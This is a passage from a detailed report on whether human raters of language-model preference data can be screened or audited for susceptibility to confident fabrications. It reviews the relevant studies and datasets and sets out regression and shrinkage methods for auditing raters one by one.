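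These correlations understate the true links because both scores contain measurement error. After correcting for the reported reliabilities, the correlation between reflection and discrimination is about 0.4 in both studies, and the one between receptivity and discrimination is about −0.3. The traits also overlap. In a further analysis, a single underlying factor accounted for most of the links between discrimination and the first four traits in the table, so giving a rater all four tests would add little to giving one or two.

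The task was still quite different from rating model answers. Participants read short claims one at a time, many of which touched on their politics or their views on vaccines. In both studies, people more readily believed claims that suited their side, and more reflective people were no better at avoiding this. Whether a rater believes a fabricated vitamin C trial depends less on loyalty to a side and more on how well the model has written it up.

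### Paid workers with a search engine

An older experiment came closer to raters' working conditions. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), about 600 paid American crowdworkers judged how truthful politicians' statements were. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a later account of the work, the workers first answered three reflection questions and had to support each judgment with a link to a source. Those who did better on the questions were better at telling true statements from false ones, but the correlation was only 0.154, about half what Hubeny and colleagues found.

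The two sets of results are compatible, so they don't show that reflection matters less when people work for pay and can look things up. The workers made about nine judgments each, compared with 80 in Hubeny and colleagues' studies, and scores based on so few judgments are mostly noise. If the underlying correlation were as strong as in the later studies, the correlation measured with nine judgments and a three-question test would be between 0.14 and 0.19. The experiment also excluded people who failed to rate an obviously true statement above an obviously false one, which would weaken the correlation further by removing some of the worst judges.

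Education and income were not significantly related to the workers' judgments. The same noise affects these results, so education may still matter, but the results don't support using a degree in place of a test of judgment.

### Spotting a machine is not spotting a mistake

A data team might also hope that people who can recognise AI writing are harder to fool with it. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested what predicts that skill. They showed 194 Americans aged 18 to 34 48 texts by humans and 48 by GPT-3.5, most of them short news items, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Participants were right 57% of the time. When shown pairs of social media comments, one by a person and one by the model, they correctly picked the human one 78% of the time.

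Fluid intelligence, measured with nine pattern-completion problems, predicted success at both tasks. The reported slope for the single texts was 0.81, meaning that a person who solved all the problems would have a d′ about 0.81 higher than one who solved none. Given how much people varied on each measure, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. The figure for the comment pairs is similar. Empathy, which the researchers thought might help people recognise a human author, had no relation to success.

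The correlation is similar to the one between reflection and telling true headlines from false ones, but identifying machine writing is a different skill from identifying false claims. In preference data both answers usually come from a model, so even a rater who could identify machine writing perfectly wouldn't know which answer contained an invented trial. Text by either a person or a model can also be true or false.

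Some of the signs people use to spot machine writing could mislead a rater. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 people with experience of language models, who identified machine-written text correctly 87.6% of the time across nine languages. One difference they noticed was that human texts contained more exact numbers, names, dates and references, while machine texts stayed general. A rater who relied on that difference could take the vitamin C answer, with its year, city, 11,000 participants and 38% reduction, for the work of a well-informed person. Although the annotators could usually tell human and machine texts apart, their preferences split about evenly between the two.

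### The study that is missing

A direct test would be to give raters a receptivity or reflection test and compare their scores with their choices between model answers. Existing studies have only parts of this. The 2020 experiment had paid workers and a reflection test, but no model answers. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people judged the accuracy of a model's answers and filled in a need for cognition questionnaire, but the researchers used the questionnaire only as a control. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, has many choices per person. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that MultiPref's makers recorded whether the 189 raters held degrees, but a degree is a weak measure of how someone thinks.

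A team could fill the gap with ordinary methods. It would need about 60 known-answer pairs, with independent experts checking which answer is accurate. Asking the raters to label the bullshit would not work, because the people Liang and colleagues asked to do this barely agreed with one another. The two answers in a pair should be equally long and detailed. Each pair should come in two versions, one in which the fabricated answer sounds confident and the accurate one hedges, and one with the tones swapped. Each rater would see one version at random, mixed in with ordinary pairs so that the purpose isn't obvious.

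Swapping the tones makes it possible to separate two weaknesses, using the same function σ as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater i chooses the accurate answer) = σ(θ_i + λ_i × s)

Here s is +1 when the accurate answer is the confident one and −1 when the fabrication is. The rater's discrimination is θ_i, and λ_i is how strongly a confident tone attracts that rater. Suppose one rater chooses the accurate answer 90% of the time when it is the confident one, but only 50% of the time when the fabrication is, as in the vitamin C pair. Another chooses it 75% of the time in both cases. Both have a θ of 1.10, but λ is 1.10 for the first and zero for the second. Receptivity might predict θ, λ, both, or neither.

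The number of pairs matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose that raters choose the accurate answer 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points in their true rates. Twenty pairs would then measure a rater's accuracy with a reliability of only 0.56, while 60 pairs would reach 0.79. With 60 pairs and 300 raters, the study would detect a true correlation of 0.25 between accuracy and reflection more than nine times in ten. At three minutes a pair, the rating would take 900 hours and cost roughly £12,000 at the £13 an hour that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers earned. The ordinary pairs, the trait tests and the experts' time would cost extra.

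The raters should be professionals, not students. They would take the trait tests on a separate day, so that their experience of the task doesn't affect their answers. The reflection puzzles that Hubeny and colleagues added, which need no arithmetic, would suit this study too. The receptivity scale should include meaningful sentences for comparison, and ideally some empty passages in the style of model answers. The researchers would also need to measure fluid intelligence, vocabulary in the language of the task, and knowledge of the topics. Otherwise, a link between receptivity and being misled might only mean that receptive raters knew less.

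The main analysis would test whether receptivity and reflection predict θ and λ after allowing for those abilities and the time each rater spent on a pair. A random half of the raters could also pick the more accurate answer instead of the better one. If receptive raters did badly only when picking the better answer, that would mean they notice the fabrications but don't mind them. All the raters could then judge 60 new pairs a month later, which would show whether the same people fall for fabrications again.

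## Auditing a preference dataset rater by rater

Until somebody runs that study, a data team can audit the comparisons it already has to find out whether some raters keep choosing confident fabrications over accurate answers while others don't.

The team's records must show who made each choice, so that the team can follow each rater from pair to pair. The team also needs truth labels from someone other than the raters, so that it can tell which choices were mistakes. Finally, it needs several raters on each pair, because a rater with a poor record may have been given harder pairs than the others.

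### What the public datasets allow

None of these five public datasets has all three:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Rater identities | Raters per item | Independent truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs of answers | Yes | 4 | No, only the raters' own opinions |
| PRISM | Answers to their own questions | Yes | 1 | No |
| PluriHarms | 150 requests, without answers | Yes | 100 | No |
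| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs of answers | Not in the standard release | 3 to 5 | No |
| MT-Bench | Answers from six models | Yes | Several, for some pairs | No |

MultiPref comes closest to supporting such an audit. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers and also said which answer was more truthful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 227 raters, while *Diverging Preferences* reports 189. By either count, the average rater judged about 200 pairs, which is plenty for an audit if enough of those pairs contain one accurate answer and one false one.

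PRISM has the opposite strengths. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own questions and scored up to four models' answers from 1 to 100. Each score is linked to the rater's pseudonym. But no two people rated the same item, as Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?*. A team could fact-check the answers, but with only one rater per question, it couldn't separate a rater's judgment from the difficulty of their questions. Someone who asks about rare diseases will meet more convincing errors than someone who asks what to cook for dinner. The models also had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for an elaborate fabrication.

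PRISM is unusual in that participants said, after each conversation, how much the factual accuracy and the writing of their favourite answer had mattered to their choice. These reasons correlated only weakly with what they had earlier said they wanted from a language model in general. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic or the design of the task may explain the gap. Still, a team can't learn how much a rater will weigh facts against style just by asking in advance.

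*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has the best overlap between raters, because 100 people each rated all 150 requests for harmfulness. But the raters did not choose between answers, and how harmful a request is depends partly on a person's values, so the dataset can show how raters differ but not who is wrong.

HelpSteer2's standard release contains averaged scores and no rater identities. *Diverging Preferences* later published the individual scores, which show how much raters disagreed about each answer. To follow a rater from one answer to the next, a team would also need to know which scores came from the same person. MT-Bench has 3,355 votes from its authors and recruited experts, so it provides little evidence about crowdworkers.

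Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset has a similar gap. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 people produced its comparisons, but the release doesn't show who made which choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had new raters judge 1,000 of those pairs while software tracked which words they uncovered with the mouse. One question asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other strayed into using mayonnaise as a weapon. A rater lingered over that odd phrase and chose the answer anyway. That choice alone doesn't show that the rater is susceptible, because each of the 300 participants judged only ten pairs, and anyone can make one strange choice in ten.

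### A formula for one rater's choices

With the right records, a team can fit a logistic regression in which every rater has their own weights:

logit P(rater j chooses A) = (β + b_j) × truth difference + (γ + g_j) × confidence difference + controls for length and position

The truth difference is +1 if only answer A is accurate, −1 if only B is, and 0 if both are accurate or both are false. The confidence difference is coded the same way for a confident tone. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the right-hand side replaces the reward lead r_A − r_B in the Bradley-Terry model. β measures how strongly accuracy attracts raters on average, and γ measures the same for a confident tone. b_j and g_j are rater j's departures from those averages. In the notation of the study proposed earlier, β + b_j is θ and γ + g_j is λ.

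Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.6. Answer A is accurate and plain, and answer B is a confident fabrication, so the truth difference is +1 and the confidence difference is −1. For an average rater, the logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of choosing A. For a susceptible rater with b = −0.4 and g = 0.9, the logit is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the chance falls to 29%. For a resistant rater with b = 0.4 and g = −0.4, the logit is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, and the chance rises to 77%.

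The picture changes when the accurate answer is also the confident one:

| Rater | Chooses the accurate answer when the fabrication is confident | Chooses the accurate answer when the accurate answer is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 83% |
| Susceptible | 29% | 89% |
| Resistant | 77% | 83% |

On the second kind of pair, the susceptible rater does best, because the confident answer is also the accurate one. This makes a simple accuracy score risky. If nine pairs out of ten are of this kind, the susceptible and resistant raters will both be right about 83% of the time and the average rater 81%, so a team that dismissed its least accurate raters would keep the susceptible one, whom it most needed to find. A real dataset could well lean this way, since Zhou and colleagues found that answers expressing certainty were right more often than hedged ones.

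Pairs in which both answers are accurate also help, because they show how strongly a rater prefers a confident tone when neither choice is a mistake. The susceptible rater would choose the more confident answer 82% of the time, compared with 65% for the average rater and 55% for the resistant one.

The audit needs to control for length because fabricated detail makes answers longer. Otherwise, g_j would partly measure a taste for long answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), where researchers produced answers at different levels of quality, the better answers were usually also longer. Under one set of assumptions, about two-thirds of the raters' preference for better answers was associated with length. A regression can't separate two features that nearly always occur together, so the team needs some pairs in which the accurate answer is longer and some in which it is shorter.

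Raters may favour whichever answer they read first or last, so an audit should control for position. In MultiPref, answer B wins 1.78 times as often as answer A, according to Jha. The order on the screen could cause this, or the file may list stronger models as B more often. A team therefore has to record where each answer appeared on the screen as well as its letter.

Some earlier models include separate terms for each rater. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents clinicians' judgments about tasks in mental healthcare, added an offset and a slope for each clinician to a Bradley-Terry model. The aim was to clean up the scores of the answers, so the clinicians' terms dropped out of the final calculation, whereas an audit would report those terms as its result.

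*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also used a mixed-effects logistic regression to study labelling errors. It counted errors both by comparing labels with a common truth and by checking whether annotators rejected their own labels and explanations as incoherent when shown them again. A data team could borrow the second check by showing raters some of their choices again, with the reasons they gave. A rater who withdraws a choice probably slipped the first time, but one who still defends it may well believe the fabrication, and paying that rater to be more careful is less likely to help.

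### Raters with few comparisons

A rater who judged only ten pairs could fall for several fabrications by bad luck. If the team ranked raters by their raw results, those with the fewest comparisons would make up most of both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there is less evidence. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the standard formula to preference data. The weight on a rater's own result is

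ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true differences between raters, and V is the variance that chance adds to this rater's result. The estimate is ω times the rater's observed difference from the average.

Suppose the susceptible rater's raw results give exactly the true g of 0.9, and raters' true values of g have a standard deviation of 0.5, so τ² is 0.25. If half the pairs contain a confident fabrication and the other half contain a confident accurate answer, V for a typical rater is roughly 5.7 divided by the number of pairs.

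| Known-answer pairs judged | Weight on the rater's own result | Estimated g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

After ten pairs, this very susceptible rater's estimate is only slightly worse than average. That is a reasonable guess, since most raters with such a result after ten pairs would be closer to average than the result suggests. But when a rater has judged few pairs, a near-average estimate mainly reflects a lack of evidence. A team should report the uncertainty next to each estimate, or it will clear raters it has hardly tested.

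Raj measured how many ratings per rater shrinkage needs when raters give scores from 0 to 100. Without shrinkage, fitting each rater separately didn't beat a single formula for everyone until there were about 20 ratings per rater. With shrinkage, the separate fits beat the single formula from about five ratings per rater, but did worse with around three. A choice between two answers carries less information than a score out of 100, so an audit of comparisons will need more ratings per rater.

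Raj's version of shrinkage improved predictions for 72% of PRISM raters but worsened them for 28%, and he warns that it does the most harm to raters who have unusual but real preferences and supplied little data. The method was also built for numerical scores. On MultiPref, where raters choose between answers, its formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. A team with comparison data should fit the choices directly, as the regression above does.

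### What disagreement reveals

Nobody appears to have published results from fitting this regression to a preference dataset. Researchers have studied quantities that are easier to measure, such as how often raters disagree.

*Diverging Preferences*, which dates from 2024, was an early attempt to explain disagreement. Raters favoured opposite answers in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out those where all the preferences were slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and worked out why raters might have split, allowing several causes for each pair:

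| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Fabrications and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or interpretation. A rater who likes short answers will often be outvoted by raters who like long ones, even when nobody has been fooled. So a team that treated frequent dissenters as unreliable would mostly remove people with minority tastes.

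The sample also leaves out the pairs that matter most, those in which all four raters believe a fabrication, because the raters agree on them and the study covers only disagreements.

Still, the figures give a rough idea of how much useful evidence MultiPref holds. If 39% of pairs produced a disagreement and errors contributed to 14% of those, then about 5% of all pairs, or some 570, are disagreements involving an error. That is around eleven for each rater. In the shrinkage example, eleven pairs would give a rater's own result a weight of only about a third. Pairs that contain an error but on which everyone agreed would add to the total, but finding them means checking answers that nobody has flagged.

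Jha looked at disagreement between groups of raters. MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the items. To avoid breaking ties, Jha kept only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of those items. They gave different labels on 23.6%, which includes cases where only one group called a tie. The results were similar for MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and its recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

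Some reversals between crowdworkers and experts would happen by chance even if the two groups judged in exactly the same way, so the 9.2% can't be read as the rate at which crowdworkers fall for things that experts see through. Suppose that all four raters independently choose the better answer 82% of the time and never call a tie. Among items where the raters within each pair agree, the two pairs would then name opposite winners about 9% of the time.

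MultiPref itself could provide a better baseline. When its two experts and two crowdworkers split two against two, there are three possible pairings, and only one puts the experts against the crowdworkers. If expertise made no difference, about a third of the even splits would have that pairing. A clearly larger share would mean that the two groups judge differently.

Even then, someone would have to find out which group was right. Experts may catch more errors, or they may just prefer more technical answers. There are about 265 reversals, few enough to fact-check by hand, and they would be a good place to start an audit.

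Despite the disagreements between groups, Jha got the same ranking of the six models whichever group's labels were used. But switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and Jha estimates that in a list of ten models, the switch would reorder at least one pair 86% of the time. Jha also conjectures that errors that cancel out in a ranking may not cancel out in training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, but didn't train a reward model to test this.

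### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in PRISM and PluriHarms by comparing the scores the same person gave to nearly identical material.

Some raters give very different scores to text that is identical or means the same thing. One PRISM participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same short greeting back each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to another that asked for the same thing in different words. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

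Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is normal among raters and varies by degree, with no separate group of bad raters to remove. The evidence is reasonable but not tidy. In PRISM, raters' scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases overall, yet the median rater was inconsistent in 56% of their cases. Both figures can hold if a few raters supplied most of the consistent cases. The researchers also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a questionnaire wouldn't identify the inconsistent raters in advance.

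Removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

Part of that difference may come from how raters use the scale. A careless rater who scores every alarming request between 90 and 100 can't produce a gap of 15 points, so they can look more consistent than an equally careless rater who uses the middle of the scale. Selecting consistent raters would then partly mean selecting severe ones, and the flipped verdicts would reflect a change in severity as well as a gain in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

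A rater's consistency can be a misleading sign of whether they catch fabrications. A rater who always chose the answer with more numbers in it would pass any test that repeats or rewords questions, just as a rater who looked everything up would. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that consistency checks can't detect raters who understand a word such as "helpful" in an unintended way, because those raters apply their own meaning steadily.

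### Raters who use the scale differently

Raj's analysis separates a rater's generosity from their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, as the example of Ana and Ben did. He trained a reward model on PRISM, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 raters, relating the rater's scores to the reward model's scores for the same answers. The line's height shows how generous the rater is, and its slope shows how much the rater's scores rise as the reward model's scores rise.

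Adjusting both the height and the slope of the line for each rater reduced the error in predicting new scores by 8.6%, compared with using a single line for everybody. Adjusting only the height reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slope by 0.7%. In this dataset, correcting for individual raters can therefore mostly fix differences in how generously they score, which matter little in direct comparisons.

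After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 raters had a line that sloped downwards, and only slightly. Others may still have been like Ben, who ranked answers in the wrong order when judged against the truth, because Raj compared raters with a reward model trained on PRISM participants' own preferences. If most participants preferred confident fabrications, the reward model would score fabrications highly, and a rater who fell for all of them would have a normal upward slope.

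Raj also proves that correcting for height and slope never changes which of two answers a rater ranks higher, as long as the slope is positive. The correction therefore leaves a susceptible rater's choices unchanged, though it helps when a developer uses the size of the scores or combines scores from different people.

Demographic data can't replace measuring individual raters. Raj tested six features, including age, education and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to the fitted lines, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their heights. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in PluriHarms harm ratings. Most of the variation in ratings came from differences between requests, which raters' traits can't explain, so traits account for a larger share of the differences between raters.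 Li and colleagues measured traits such as values, empathy and imagination, but neither they nor Raj tested whether cognitive reflection or bullshit receptivity predicts anything about a rater.

### MultiPref's truthfulness ratings

MultiPref's raters marked which answer in each pair was more truthful. These ratings look like the missing truth labels, and only one published analysis appears to use them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) pools them with ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, so its results don't isolate truthfulness, but they do show how useful the ratings are.

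The researchers used a cautious rule to predict each rater's overall choice. If a rater marked one answer as better in at least one of the three respects and worse in none, the rule predicted that the rater would choose that answer. Otherwise it made no prediction. The test covered 80 raters who had judged enough pairs.

When the rule used a rater's own marks, it contradicted that rater's choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When it used the average marks of the other three raters, it contradicted the choice in 780 of the same cases (28.8%). Averaging doesn't explain the increase, because on a slightly smaller set the rule contradicted 29.9% of choices when it used one other rater's marks, against 0.6% when it used the rater's own.

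These figures also put an upper limit on how often raters knowingly ranked something else above truth. Across 3,515 choices with a clear winner, the raters' own marks supported the choice 92% of the time, so at most 8% of these choices went to an answer the rater marked as less truthful. Either raters seldom sacrifice truth for other qualities, or they decide which answer they like and then mark it as the truthful one.

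Hosking and colleagues found that overall impressions affect raters' judgments of fact, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least some of it. A rater won over by the Zurich trial would probably also mark that answer as more truthful. If a team used raters' own marks as the truth difference in the regression, this rater would get a high β + b_j, and the most thoroughly fooled person would appear to be excellent at telling true answers from false ones.

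A team could avoid that circularity by using other people's ratings. In MultiPref, it could treat the two experts' truthfulness ratings as provisional labels and test the crowdworkers against them without collecting new ratings. This would at least show whether some crowdworkers depart from the experts mainly when the answer the experts rated less truthful sounds more confident. But the experts often disagree with each other, and an invented trial may fool them too.

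Using fellow crowdworkers as the standard would be worse. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examined SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries. Each crowdworker's ratings matched the average of the other four fairly well (0.61 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect), but the crowdworkers' overall ratings had almost no relation to the experts' (0.07). The crowdworkers shared some standard other than the experts' or simply the length of the summary. Methods that estimate a rater's reliability from agreement with other votes would have rated these crowdworkers highly. AI judges aren't neutral either, since all three that Jha tested agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more than with its experts.

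### Adding the missing labels

The people checking the facts need sources and enough time to use them, and they shouldn't know how the raters voted. Other people should score how confident each answer sounds, because a checker who has just found an invented trial in an answer may no longer hear that answer as convincing.

A team auditing MultiPref could start with the 265 reversals between experts and crowdworkers, then look for the 570 or so disagreements that involve an error. Both groups contain only disagreements, so the team would also need a random sample of unanimous pairs. Otherwise the audit would miss the fabrications that fooled everyone and make raters look more different than they are.

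Even the 570 pairs wouldn't be enough to identify susceptible raters, but they might show that such raters exist, because every rater contributes to the estimate of how much raters differ. With eleven pairs per rater and the figures from the shrinkage example, chance alone would give the raw values of g a variance of about 0.5. Real differences with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise that variance by roughly 50%. Across 200 raters, chance would usually move the variance by only about 10%, so a 50% increase would stand out.

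The real margin would be smaller, because these calculations assume that the fabrication is the more confident answer in half the pairs. In practice it probably is in most of them, which makes it hard to tell whether a rater is bad at recognizing the truth or strongly drawn to confidence. Some raters will also have judged more pairs on subjects they know, so the regression should include a term for the topic.

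Raters can differ widely even when the overall result is stable. In *JudgmentBench*, raters chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, and leaving out any one rater moved that figure only to between 66.1% and 67.5%, yet individual raters' results varied a lot. No single person has much influence on an average, however easily they are fooled, so the team has to estimate the spread between raters directly. If the spread in g is close to zero, there is little point in testing raters one by one for their attraction to confident answers.

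## Choosing raters

If an audit shows that some raters resist confident fabrications much better than others, a team can try to hire more people like them. It could test applicants for cognitive reflection or bullshit receptivity, look for people who know the subject, check how often applicants agree with the team's own labels, or give them known-answer pairs and count the mistakes. Known-answer pairs seem best in principle because they test the skill itself. Developers have mostly relied on qualifications and agreement with their own labels.

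### Published screening tests

Developers publish little about how they choose and train raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents on six families of language models and found only limited detail on either. The fullest accounts are a few years old.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests for people applying to be raters. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, mainly on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, applicants graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. In the fourth, they had to write some answers themselves.

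OpenAI's screen for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) was looser. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better, and made the final choice of raters subjectively. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, annotators rated and ranked 100 samples that experts had already labeled, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the main annotation.

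Other projects mainly check that raters are paying attention. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgments after collecting them, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour.

As described, none of these screens includes a reasoning puzzle or tests specifically for belief in fabrications. An attention check catches a rater who isn't reading, but not one who reads the Zurich trial closely and believes it.

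### Agreement with the developer

An agreement test selects people who understand the guidelines and share the developer's taste. It is cheap to run once staff have labelled the test items. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) used ten examples and accepted applicants who scored above 80%, which yielded 21 raters at $15 an hour. Applicants can game such a test by learning the house style, either from the guidelines or from someone who has already passed.

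Applicants also score higher on the test if they share the developer's mistakes. Suppose staff labels are right on 80% of pairs containing a fabrication. An applicant who gets every pair right will agree with the staff 80% of the time, while one who makes the same mistakes as the staff will agree every time. On a test of 31 such pairs with Meta's pass mark, the applicant who is always right would fail about three times in four.

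Instructions can have a similar effect. OpenAI told the raters who labelled its training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness. If its researchers used the same priority when they labelled the test items, applicants who put truthfulness first would have scored lower.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, includes one of the few direct tests of this kind of screening. The researchers hired people to compare summaries, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the worst performers. On one set of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Leaving out the work of raters with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

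That is discouraging, but it doesn't show that screening for resistance to fabrications would fail. The raters had already passed one screen, so the differences between them may have been small, and removing raters also removes data. "Accurate" here also means good at predicting people's choices, so a reward model that had learned from its raters to favour fabrications would still count as accurate.

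### Degrees and subject knowledge

A specialist can sometimes recognise a false claim without looking it up. In the experiments on irrelevant talk about the brain, only the neuroscientists resisted it. Their advantage came from knowing the field, so a team would need different specialists for medicine, law and tax.

People with graduate degrees can be cheap to hire. For *M2-Verify* (2026), researchers hired 92 people with graduate degrees in health or science for an average of $14 an hour, using the filters on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. A practising cardiologist would presumably cost far more. A degree is easy to claim on a profile, and it doesn't guarantee agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues report that MultiPref's experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, yet Jha found that two of these experts judging the same pair disagreed about half the time.

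Testing knowledge directly is safer, but applicants can use a chatbot to pass the test. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, required applicants to answer seven out of ten background questions correctly for each paper. The researchers told them to use only their own knowledge. A language model helped prepare the correct answers, so an applicant who pasted the questions into a chatbot would probably have done very well.

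In an early experiment, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared ordinary crowdworkers with more educated raters on answers containing planted errors. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, including correct answers, answers with factual errors and shorter versions of each. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were hard to miss. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

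The 377 crowdworkers judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 200 of them. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. If one answer's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score against the other is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a tie as half. Their ratings imply these expected scores for a correct answer against a flawed one of about the same length:

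| Errors in the flawed answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| One minor | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor | 58% | 69% |
| Several major | 59% | 83% |

The graduates were much better at penalising major errors. But a single invented name or wrong number, the kind of error most like the Zurich trial, hardly affected either group's choices.

The correct answer's expected score against a correct answer half as long was 67%, so the crowdworkers weren't just clicking at random, and length mattered more to them than several major errors did. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowdworkers rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally (963 and 955), which suggests they weren't simply putting other qualities ahead of truth.

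The graduates' figures are rough, because 200 comparisons across 66 possible match-ups is only about three each. The graduates also weren't judging as subject experts, since Wu and Aji had chosen questions that anyone could answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for differences in how careful raters are than for any benefit from a particular degree.

The problem occurred even though every crowdworker in the experiment had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. Reputation seems to help more when the answer is on the page. In *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, Łajewska and Balog (2023) asked people to highlight the parts of a passage that answered a question. "Master" workers, whom Amazon's Mechanical Turk had vetted, matched expert highlighting much better than regular workers did (0.54 against 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match),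 and cost $0.38 a paragraph instead of $0.36. A careful reader can do that task well, but would have to look beyond the text to discover that nobody ran the Zurich trial.

### What a trait test would gain

A reflection or receptivity test takes a few minutes and needs no expert labels, so it is the cheapest screen to set up. How much it helps depends on r, the correlation between the test score and resistance to fabrications, and on the share of applicants that the team keeps:

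average gain in resistance = r × average test score of the people kept

Both the gain and the test score are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top half of applicants averages 0.80 and the top quarter averages 1.27.

| Share kept | Applicants tested per rater hired | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
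| Top quarter | 4 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The 0.3 is an assumption, close to the correlation between reflection and the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The 0.15 is close to the result for paid workers who had a search engine. The true figure for preference rating is unknown.

These gains are small. With r at 0.3, about 40% of the rejected half would be more resistant than the typical applicant. Suppose that 60% of applicants' votes would go to fabrications like the Zurich trial, with a standard deviation of 12 points across individuals. Keeping the top half on the trait test lowers that share to about 57%, and keeping the top quarter lowers it to 55%, so the fabrications still get most of the votes. To bring the share down to 50%, the team would have to keep only about seven applicants in every thousand.

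Cheating would make the gains even smaller. Many crowdworkers have already seen the bat-and-ball problem. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* used reworded puzzles, such as how long nine farmers need to plant nine trees if three farmers plant three trees in three hours. The tempting answer is nine hours, but the correct answer is three. Rewording helps against applicants who have memorised an answer, but applicants can still use a chatbot to solve the new version.

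It's hard to say how many applicants cheat in these ways. If 30% did and they all got full marks, but their resistance was average, the gain from keeping the top half would fall from 0.24 to 0.14. A stricter cut-off would make this worse, because a team that kept only the top quarter could fill every place with cheats, except any that went to honest applicants who also got full marks.

Receptivity scales are even easier to game, because anyone who guesses their purpose can give every statement the lowest rating. It helps to include meaningful statements and score the difference between their ratings and those of the nonsense, although a chatbot could probably tell the two apart. *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports Littrell's warning that the corporate scale isn't yet ready for screening employees or making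 hiring decisions. Littrell also warned researchers against using any one scale for every purpose, because receptivity depends heavily on context.

### Evidence from fact-checking

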